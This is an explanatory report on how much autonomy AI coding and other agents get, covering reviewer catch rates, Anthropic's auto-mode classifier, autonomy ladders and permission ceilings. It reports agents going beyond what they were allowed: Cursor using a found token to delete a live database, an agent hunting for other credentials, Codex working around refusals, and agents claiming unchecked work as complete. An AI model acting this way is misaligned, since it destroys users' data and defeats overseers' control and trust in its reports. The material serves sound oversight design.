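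Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000. It monitored nearly 700 meetings, and Friday usually handled at least half of a user's delays alone. None of the serious mistakes happened again. This result is encouraging evidence for stating costs explicitly, although some of the users had built the system and there was no comparison group. Some users began arriving a minute or two early so that their agent wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting.

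### What experienced users do

In early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval of each action by default, but users could switch to full auto-approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions chose it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

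Anthropic sees this as trust building steadily and a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users haven't simply stopped watching. But interruptions would probably rise with auto-approval even if people paid no more attention than before, because someone who approves every action can say no at the next prompt and has little need to interrupt. Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so few people could have interrupted it.

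Habit is another possible explanation. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 32% said they watched less closely once an agent had worked reliably. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring." Another had three hours to deliver some work and read nothing.

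The agent's reliability is the only good reason for a trust model to grant it more autonomy. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a system shouldn't treat repeated clicks on "allow" as proof that the user wants the same decision made automatically in future. Friday collected better evidence by asking its users directly about future decisions, but it still went wrong.

The figures may also reflect who keeps using the product. Anthropic's comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day. Such people probably differed from casual users from the start. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users auto-approve everything, and 500 of the other 800 give up early. The share of auto-approvers then rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Following the same people over time would help show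 whether individuals change.

Anthropic also mentions that everyone starts with manual approval because it is the default, so some of the increase in autonomy may just be people finding the setting they prefer. It adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions. The usage data therefore show that experienced users allow more autonomy, but not how much of that autonomy the agent's track record justifies.

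### A test with planted commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test of whether reviewers stop dangerous actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built workspace. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run either way.

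Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
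|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers and the check together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the check missed, so including them would have added almost nothing. However, a person who saw only a few prompts a day might be more alert than the testers were.

Anthropic makes the product, and it published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans. The workspace was artificial, so a disaster there would not have hurt the testers, and people paid to finish a coding task have a reason to click through prompts. A developer guarding a live database would probably do better, though people may also be more careful than usual when they know someone is evaluating them. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers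 from the start, which could also explain the decline over a session. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of the gap between 13.6% and 89%, because it is so large.

Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts. When most requests are harmless, a high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Users' settings are better evidence of how much attention they pay. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

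Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They clearly read plans more critically than single commands, although many of these rejections may be disagreements about approach rather than attempts to stop something dangerous. A plan is also easier to judge because it describes the purpose of the work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line, and some ask only whether to allow "this action".

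Such prompts can defeat even an attentive reviewer. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports about agents and files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. (Some reports involved both.)

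Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than the tester study. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

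These sessions weren't a random sample, so the difference may come from how the safety systems flagged sessions. For example, if manual approval and auto mode each had 63 harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Users also chose their own mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

### When people do better

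People stopped many more unwanted actions in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unwanted actions.

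The conditions were much easier than in the tester study. There were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Failure was also defined differently. Most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach because nobody had asked for the call. Someone who lets an agent buy $12 of travel insurance may simply want the insurance. The 59.6% suggests that people refuse far more often when they can see what an action will do, but it doesn't measure how well they detect danger.

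In another version, a model automatically allowed eight of the 18 actions, all of them necessary, and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than people who saw every action did. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten therefore didn't make participants more selective, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

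Asking people to set rules in advance worked worst. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% of all overreach. Yan's participants felt about equally in control in all three versions, so a reviewer's sense of control is a poor guide to how much overreach the reviewer catches.

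A company could measure its reviewers' catch rate the way Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a planted command that never runs. Without such a test, it would have to guess the rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to well over half.

### What weak review does to the threshold

The cost-based rule sets the approval threshold at 1 − *c*/(*dL*), where *c* is the cost of a review, *d* is the share of failures the reviewer catches, and *L* is the loss from a failure. If a review costs $5, a failure costs $200, and reviewers catch 13.6% of failures, as the testers did, the threshold is 1 − 5/(0.136 × 200), or about 0.82. With a perfect reviewer, it would be 0.975. An action with 90% reliability has an expected loss of $20, and the $5 review prevents only $2.72 of it.

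This is a good reason not to pay $5 for such a review, but it isn't evidence that the agent deserves more autonomy. The action still loses $20 on average, and dropping the review without adding a better check or a way to undo the damage would save only the $5.

The 0.82 threshold also applies only to $200 failures. If a failure costs $20,000, even this reviewer's check is worth paying $5 for until the agent's reliability passes 0.998. Deleting a live database should still require approval, but the reviewer would miss most mistakes, so the company would also need protection that doesn't depend on the reviewer, such as a fixed ceiling.

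The calculation also combines the price of a careful review with the catch rate of a quick one. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or eight seconds each, which costs 13 cents at $60 an hour. At that price and a catch rate of 13.6%, the threshold is 0.995, so quick reviews could be worthwhile for most actions if they didn't interrupt other work. Five dollars would buy five minutes at the same hourly rate, and a person who spent that long on a clearly dangerous command would presumably catch it far more than 13.6% of the time.

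The catch rate may also depend on how many actions the gate holds for review, because each extra prompt can tire the reviewer. If a review costs $5 and a failure costs $200, testers' 17% catch rate early in a session gives a threshold of 0.85, and their 5% catch rate after 50 prompts gives 0.5. A gate that holds fewer actions might therefore get better reviews of them.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the review of 125 coding-agent actions, most of them hard to judge. A model scored how risky each action was, and a gate sent the riskiest to a simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. In that version, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked every action, compared with 42% when it checked only the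 riskiest 64%.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and says the result follows directly from that assumption. The simulation is useful for showing that more review can make a system less safe, but companies shouldn't copy the 64% figure. The testers in Anthropic's study caught only about 17% even at the start, which is worse than Turan's reviewer at its most tired.

### Replacing the reviewer with an automated check

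An automated check can review thousands of actions at little cost and without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's check worked at launch. It skipped actions that couldn't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project that the user could easily review later. For everything else, a model first gave a quick yes-or-no answer, erring toward blocking. If it flagged an action, the same model reviewed the action again, more slowly, and reasoned about whether to block it.

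Both stages saw the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue its way past the check. When it tried leaving in both the explanations and the tool results, the check became worse at catching overreach. This supports the earlier worry that an agent's explanations could mislead a critic, and is a reason for a trust model to hide them from the reviewer. Auto mode as described uses neither a track record nor stated confidence, so a trust model could add both.

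On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the slower second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

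Even with these errors, the cost-based rule strongly favours running the check. Suppose the check costs one cent per action and each false alarm wastes an action worth $20. The total cost is then about nine cents per action. If a failure costs $200, the threshold for skipping the check is about 0.9995 whether it catches 83% or 89% of failures, and few agents will ever have a track record good enough to reach that.

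The check's rules address the kind of mistake that destroyed PocketOS's database. One example from Anthropic's incident log is an agent that hit a login error and began searching for other access tokens, much as Cursor did. Auto mode is meant to block this, but it is unknown whether it would have stopped Cursor. If it misses one such action in six, a company that often faces this situation will eventually lose some data. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of critical infrastructure.

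A block doesn't necessarily end the attempt either. Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer route and hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from another coding agent, Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. A log that stores only "denied" doesn't record whether a refusal applied to one command or to the whole approach.

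### Trust between AI agents

An automated reviewer that remembers past work might also check less as it gains experience. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tested whether language models do this with a teammate. In each game, four agents had to assemble a four-part password to escape a room. Each agent could see only its own arithmetic puzzle, but could spend one of its four coins to check another agent's. An agent could volunteer a complete password at any time. The right password freed everyone, but a wrong one killed the volunteer. If nobody volunteered in a round, a random agent died. Agents that escaped kept their remaining coins.

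Three of the agents ran on the model being tested. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could choose when it gave a wrong answer. The table shows the average number of checks per game. In the first column, the agents had no memory of earlier games.

| Model | No memory | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
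| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four larger models checked roughly 60% to 85% less when their teammate had a clean record. Three of them checked noticeably more if the teammate had made one mistake at the start, even though it was right in the next ten games. Sonnet's total barely differed. When the teammate failed twice after three good games, checking rose again, from 1.33 to 2.51 per game for Opus and from 2.20 to 2.87 for Sonnet. Checking then fell only gradually, and most models hadn't returned to their lowest level by the eleventh game.

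Chen also found that the timing of failures affected checking in a way that a simple trust model wouldn't reproduce. After failures in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable teammate. After failures in games 1 and 5, it aimed only 24%, although the second failure was more recent. The Beta model treats the two records identically if it has no forgetting factor, and if it has one, it trusts the teammate with the more recent failure less. The models may have treated two failures in a row as a pattern and two separate ones as accidents. That would be sensible when reviewing an agent after a bad software update, but it could make a reviewer too forgiving of an agent that fails at regular intervals.

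After a single failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at the teammate that had failed, while the two Claude models spread theirs across the whole team. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reduced its checking of any teammate and earned the fewest coins, and 99% of its deaths came in rounds when nobody volunteered. The game punishes delay heavily, whereas a database deletion can usually wait. Chen ran each test only five or ten times per model, with simple puzzles and one set of payoffs, so the differences between models are tentative.

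People can lose trust in an agent even when nothing has failed. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, had 30 people judge scenarios in which an assistant took the initiative. Their trust fell sharply after the assistant once acted at the wrong level of autonomy, even though the outcome was correct, and it didn't necessarily recover when the assistant returned to the level they wanted. A track record that logs only outcomes would count that action as a success, which would move the agent closer to acting alone. The log also needs to record when an action worked but the user had wanted the agent to ask first.

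## Proposed rules for granting, capping and withdrawing autonomy

A company that logs outcomes, corrections and refusals still needs rules for using the log to raise or lower an agent's autonomy. In most published proposals, an agent starts at a low autonomy level, moves up when its record meets some standard, and drops back when something goes wrong. These proposals come mainly from engineers and security specialists, so they show what practitioners recommend but don't establish that the rules prevent harm.

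### How an autonomy ladder works

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, set out a ladder for coding agents.

| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | Applies every change | None |
| L1 | Edit files in a workspace | Approves steps | A log that separates successful edits from attempted ones |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without step-by-step approval | Reviews only work whose checks failed or never ran | Every claim of completion checked or flagged, few unchecked edits, no leaked credentials |
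| L3 | Run several sessions and sub-agents that build on each other | Audits samples | A traceable history for all work passed between sessions, and checks behind at least 95% of completion claims |
| L4 | Merge and deploy code within a policy | Sets the policy and reviews audits | Signed proof of each file's origin, completion confirmed by independent tests, automatic loss of autonomy if results worsen |

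An agent earns each level of autonomy for one class of task at a time. It drops to a lower level automatically if a measure crosses its limit, for example because a new model leaves more edits unchecked. Khan and Kumar K S place their own prototype at L1, partly because it can detect that a check ran but not whether the code passed.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) also proposes a separate record for each class of action, since hundreds of clean service restarts don't show whether an agent can safely replace a credential. Before considering a promotion, the team defines a correct outcome and decides how large a rise in failures would rule the promotion out. It then logs every proposal, estimates the uncertainty in the results, and tests whether reviewers understand what they are approving. For example, reviewers might have to predict which resources an action will affect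 and work out how to undo it before seeing the answer. If the evidence supports promotion, the agent moves up one level.

The numbers in such rules are mostly guesses. Jarmak traces one suggested standard, that reviewers approve about 95% of proposals unchanged, to a single practitioner article that did not base it on measurement. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, recommends three, five and then eight work cycles before successive promotions. How much evidence those cycles provide depends on how many tasks each contains. Eight cycles of 20 tasks without a failure would support a reliability of about 98%, but eight cycles of five would support only 93%.

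Demotion is usually faster than promotion. Under *HAIF*, an agent drops a level immediately after a critical error, after two consecutive cycles above the permitted error rate, or when the team no longer has the capacity to check its work. Any team member can trigger the drop. Fast demotion makes sense because a needless demotion only adds some reviews, while a late one could lead to the loss of a database. Waiting for a second bad cycle is also sensible for minor errors, because a good agent that exceeds the permitted rate by chance in one cycle out of ten will exceed it in both of two given cycles only 1% of the time.

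Automatic demotion works only if someone notices the failures. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, uses patterns of human overrides to trigger a review and possible demotion. But at the design's second-highest level of autonomy, the agent handles approved types of incident with no human involvement, so there would be few overrides. The company would need random audits instead.

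### Measures that mislead

A rising approval rate can mean that an agent is ready for promotion or that reviewers have stopped reading its work. Jarmak recommends comparing the rate with what happens after approval. Suppose reviewers approve 80 of 100 code changes without edits in March and 95 of 100 in April, while the number the company later rolls back rises from three to nine. The agent now meets a 95% approval standard, even though three times as many bad changes are getting through. Some rollbacks happen weeks later, so the log has to link them to the original approval.

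The approval rate can also hide the reviewer's corrections. If a reviewer corrects which customer's data each database query reads before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, even though the agent would have got every query wrong alone. The log therefore needs to record what the reviewer changed, because switching the target from the live database to a test copy matters for promotion and fixing a comma does not.

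Leaving out proposals that were never executed also makes the agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose an agent proposes 100 database migrations. Reviewers approve 60, of which 57 succeed. They reject 25, and the other 15 time out or the agent drops them. In a log of executed actions, the agent has a 95% success rate, although reviewers approved only 60 of its 100 proposals. If the company then removed the approval gate, the agent could carry out the kinds of migration that reviewers rejected.

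*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) bases promotion on the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The rate must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. The agent must also pass an automatic quality test, if a validated one exists, and a person must authorise the promotion. Taken literally, the requirement to improve excludes an agent that never needed correcting, because its rate can't fall, even though an agent whose rate falls from 30% to 8% can qualify under a 10% limit. An agent that hasn't changed will also appear to improve almost half the time by chance.

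Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional errors to check that reviewers are still paying attention. They work for Pheo, the company developing the system. In their pilot, one model scored another's answers to 40 to 60 prompts per test condition. The pilot didn't test whether the promotion rule picks the right agents.

### Should a good record raise the limit?

If an agent's permissions never change, a company must either review routine work forever or take a large risk on the first day. Supporters of earned autonomy see it as a way to avoid that choice. Weber and Taneja write that "heavy human oversight limits scale, while broad autonomy outruns accountability." *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that expanding autonomy in steps keeps the harm from early mistakes small, because an agent's authority stays in proportion to the evidence about it.

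The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, makes a similar case to executives in *The Agentic Trust Framework*, in which an agent starts as an "Intern" and can rise to "Principal". Its follow-up article, *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*, lists the requirements for promotion: performance, security validation, business value, incident record and governance sign-off. An intern may only observe, and any significant incident triggers demotion.

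Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, accept gradual promotion but insist on a fixed ceiling above it. In their model, a user's grant of authority fixes the full set of effects that the agent may ever have under that grant, and a smaller set that is active at the start. The agent can lose active permissions at any time, but can gain or regain them only by meeting conditions on evidence. The system then calculates

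active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

where ∩ means whatever the two sets have in common. Suppose the ceiling covers editing code, running tests and pushing changes to a shared branch, and the agent starts with the first two. A good record could add pushing. If it also led the system to propose deleting live storage, the calculation would remove that permission again. This limit holds whatever the evidence says, even if the agent has forged its entire record.

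The proof makes the demanding assumption that a monitor outside the agent's control observes every consequential action and correctly predicts what it will do. A ceiling on Cursor's listed tools wouldn't have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because Cursor used a token it had found. The deletion would have failed if that token had lacked permission to delete storage.

Zhang and Zhang argue for the ceiling mainly on security grounds. A record of good work shows that an agent is competent, but not that it will resist a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The agent also produces much of the evidence for its own promotion by completing tasks and passing tests. If it can produce everything that each promotion requires, an attacker who controls it can get it promoted to the top level. In the worst case, then, the company faces a compromised agent at the highest level it can reach by its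 own conduct, even if it's on the lowest level today.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because both let a person raise an agent's autonomy. Zhang and Zhang cite the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, along with guidance from Amazon Web Services and the security company KnowBe4, as examples of expanding autonomy after good performance. But the Alliance requires sign-off, and Weber and Taneja require a person to authorise every promotion. Zhang and Zhang count a fresh human signature as evidence that an agent can't manufacture, and they let a user replace the ceiling by issuing a new grant. A manager who signs a higher ceiling after reading a good record is doing much the same thing as one who approves a promotion.

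It is still disputed whether promotion should ever be automatic at every level, and whether some actions should always need approval, however good the agent's record. Jarmak argues that irreversible actions that could do widespread damage should always require approval, partly because no realistic record could rule out a rare disaster.

The dispute hardly matters for routine work. If an agent edits and tests code 1,000 times a month, reviewing each action at $5 costs $5,000 a month. Either approach lets the agent earn permission to do this work without review, because any sensible ceiling would allow it.

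The fixed ceiling is better for deleting live storage. For a company that does this ten times a year, requiring approval every time would cost $50 a year. Removing the requirement would save only that $50 and risk a ruinous loss.

A permanent approval requirement is harder to justify when irreversible actions are common and cheap. Suppose an agent issues 2,000 refunds a month, gets 98% right, and loses $40 on each mistake. The mistakes cost $1,600 a month, while reviewing every refund would cost $10,000. In such cases, the ceiling can limit the damage instead of requiring approval for every action. Zhang and Zhang's grants can include a maximum number of actions, and a company could also cap the size of each refund. If the agent can issue at most 100 unreviewed refunds a day, each capped at $50, it can't issue more than $5,000 a day in unreviewed refunds, whatever its record.

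Zhang and Zhang present a formal model but have no measurements yet. They acknowledge that a high ceiling gives little protection and a low one interrupts useful work, and the model doesn't show where to set the ceiling.

### When a record lapses

A track record describes one configuration of an agent. Jarmak argues that a new model version, new prompts or a change in the surrounding software reopens the question of how much autonomy to grant. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make an earlier grant of autonomy outdated.

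| What changes | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| What controls the agent | A new model, prompt or stored memory | Measure the agent again, and continue only if the grant allows for this change |
| Capability | A new tool, credential or network connection | Recalculate permissions, then reduce them or request a new grant |
| Delegation | A new sub-agent | Give it narrower permissions, tied to its part of the task |
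| Phase of the task | Moving from testing code to deploying it | Set permissions separately for each phase |
| Sources the agent relies on | Text from a web page becomes a stored rule | Track where it came from, and review before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | A weaker approval policy or sandbox | Block actions, and require an update from outside the agent |

The change of phase from testing to deployment is easy to miss because the agent's model, memory and tools can stay exactly the same. After the change, however, a mistake affects customers.

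In Zhang and Zhang's model, each grant of autonomy lists the kinds of change that leave it in force. Any other change suspends the grant before the next consequential action, even if that action is well below the ceiling. The list is hard to get right. If every change suspended the grant, an agent that saves a note after each task would lose its autonomy each time. If only new tools suspended it, an agent given a new model would keep all the autonomy granted on the old model's record.

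An agent that must start its record again, needs 299 reviewed successes and completes 20 tasks a day will take 15 working days to rebuild it. If its model changes monthly, it would spend most of each month under review. Khan and Kumar K S propose replaying the same set of tasks on each new version and comparing the results, which could shorten the wait for tasks that are safe to repeat. The top level of *Autonomous Incident Resolution* makes the problem permanent because it lets an agent refine its own procedures, and each refinement changes the agent that earned the level.

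Continuous authorization recalculates an agent's permissions while it works. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to current conditions. Suppose tests show that a trading agent performs well in calm markets, and then prices start to swing wildly. The test results are still valid but no longer apply, so the system withdraws the claims that depended on them and reduces the agent's permissions, perhaps by lowering its trading limits or requiring approval for each order. Permissions can recover when applicable evidence returns, but never beyond a ceiling that the person or organisation in charge has declared.

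A reduction could still come too late for actions that the system has approved but not yet carried out. Shajari therefore numbers each version of the agent's permissions and attaches the number to every approval. In one example, the system approves an order under version 41 and puts it in a queue. Before the order goes out, the agent's trading limit falls and the version becomes 42. The last checkpoint before the market rejects the order because its version number is out of date, and the order then needs a completely new approval.

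Shajari tested this with a simulated broker, and the software reduced permissions, restored them and rejected outdated orders as intended. The tests covered one setting and give little evidence about whether the rules would prevent harmful trades. The software can respond only to changes it detects, so the old record might stay in force if a provider updated a model without announcing it.

In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) recommends that security teams keep a table with one row for each workflow. The row records how much autonomy the agent has for each kind of action, who answers for it, where the approval gate is, what risk remains, and which events reopen the decision. Each row also has an expiry date, which is a simple safeguard against undetected changes. For an agent that removes phishing emails, a team might allow it to read every mailbox without approval but require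 approval to delete messages, because a wrong deletion can be permanent.

### Who writes the record

Coding agents write much of the log that promotion depends on. Khan and Kumar K S analysed 45 real working sessions between one developer and the coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor, from April to October 2026. The agent marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files for them. For 186 of these (57.8%), the log shows no check by a person or a tool between the edit and the claim of completion. The other 42.2% had been checked, but L3 requires 95%. Khan and Kumar K S also estimate that 23.4% of the exchanges in which the agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit.

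These figures are a good reason not to count an agent's claim of completion as a success, though one person's sessions with one product can't establish a general rate. They don't show that the unchecked work was wrong, and the developer may have tested some of it by hand, which the log wouldn't record. On the other hand, the prototype counts a check even if the code failed it.

Soei stores its log as a chain. Each entry includes a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code, so altering an old entry breaks every code after it. This makes tampering detectable, but it can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. The log therefore has to get its facts from somewhere other than the agent's account, such as the editor's confirmation that an edit succeeded. Of the 3,548 edits the agent requested, 40 had no such confirmation.

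Zhang and Zhang recommend granting an agent a dangerous permission only when there is at least one piece of evidence that the agent can't produce, such as a human signature, an outside audit or a test it can't run on itself. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues suggest for governing agents could serve as this evidence if an independent party issued them.

Faults in the approval gate can also make the record false. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions that only a person could make, then audited it and found that some scripts skipped the queue when a component was missing. The system could then report an approval that no person had given. Jarmak recommends testing a gate in a contained environment by rejecting actions, letting requests time out and removing components one at a time, then checking that nothing runs.

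### What prescribers say about confidence thresholds

When a company sets an approval rule, it bears most of the losses itself, but in medicine patients bear them. The question of who should choose the threshold is already practical, because a pilot programme in Utah allows an AI agent to process prescription renewals for 192 drugs. For *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians authorised to prescribe. Three-quarters were physicians, and most came from a single university-associated hospital system.

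Few respondents wanted AI agents to prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. Support was at most 5% for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. It was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them.

The survey then described an agent with calibrated confidence that stops and hands a case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. When asked how much this would affect their willingness to permit AI prescribing, 67.4% of respondents chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without such a mechanism. Many of them may oppose AI prescribing even with the mechanism, because support was low at the start and the question had no option for people who reject AI prescribing in any form, who could truthfully have chosen the same answer. LaRocco and colleagues also conclude that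 the mechanism wouldn't be enough to win broad support.

Respondents also rated the safety of two agents on a five-point scale, where 3 meant about as safe as an agent that never hands cases over. They gave an average of 3.71 to an agent with calibrated confidence and 2.06 to one with uncalibrated confidence. They apparently thought a badly calibrated gate was less safe than no gate, perhaps because it gives false reassurance. But they saw the two agents side by side, labelled "calibrated" and "uncalibrated", which may have exaggerated the difference, and the ratings are opinions, not measurements of safety.

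Clinicians wanted different information depending on why the agent was unsure about a case it handed to them. If several drugs were reasonable and the evidence favoured none, 71.0% wanted a summary of the options with the agent's confidence in each. If the agent had seen few similar patients in training, only 36.9% wanted that summary, and 46.9% wanted the patient's clinical data with no recommendation. If an approval gate passed on only a low confidence score, the reviewer would not know why the agent was unsure.

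No single party had majority support for setting the threshold. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies representing several groups together received 59.5% of the answers, while AI companies received 5.3%. The right threshold depends on the harm from errors and the burden of reviews, as well as on how an agent's confidence relates to its error rate. A developer may know that relationship best, but a company selling the agent has an interest in keeping reviews rare.
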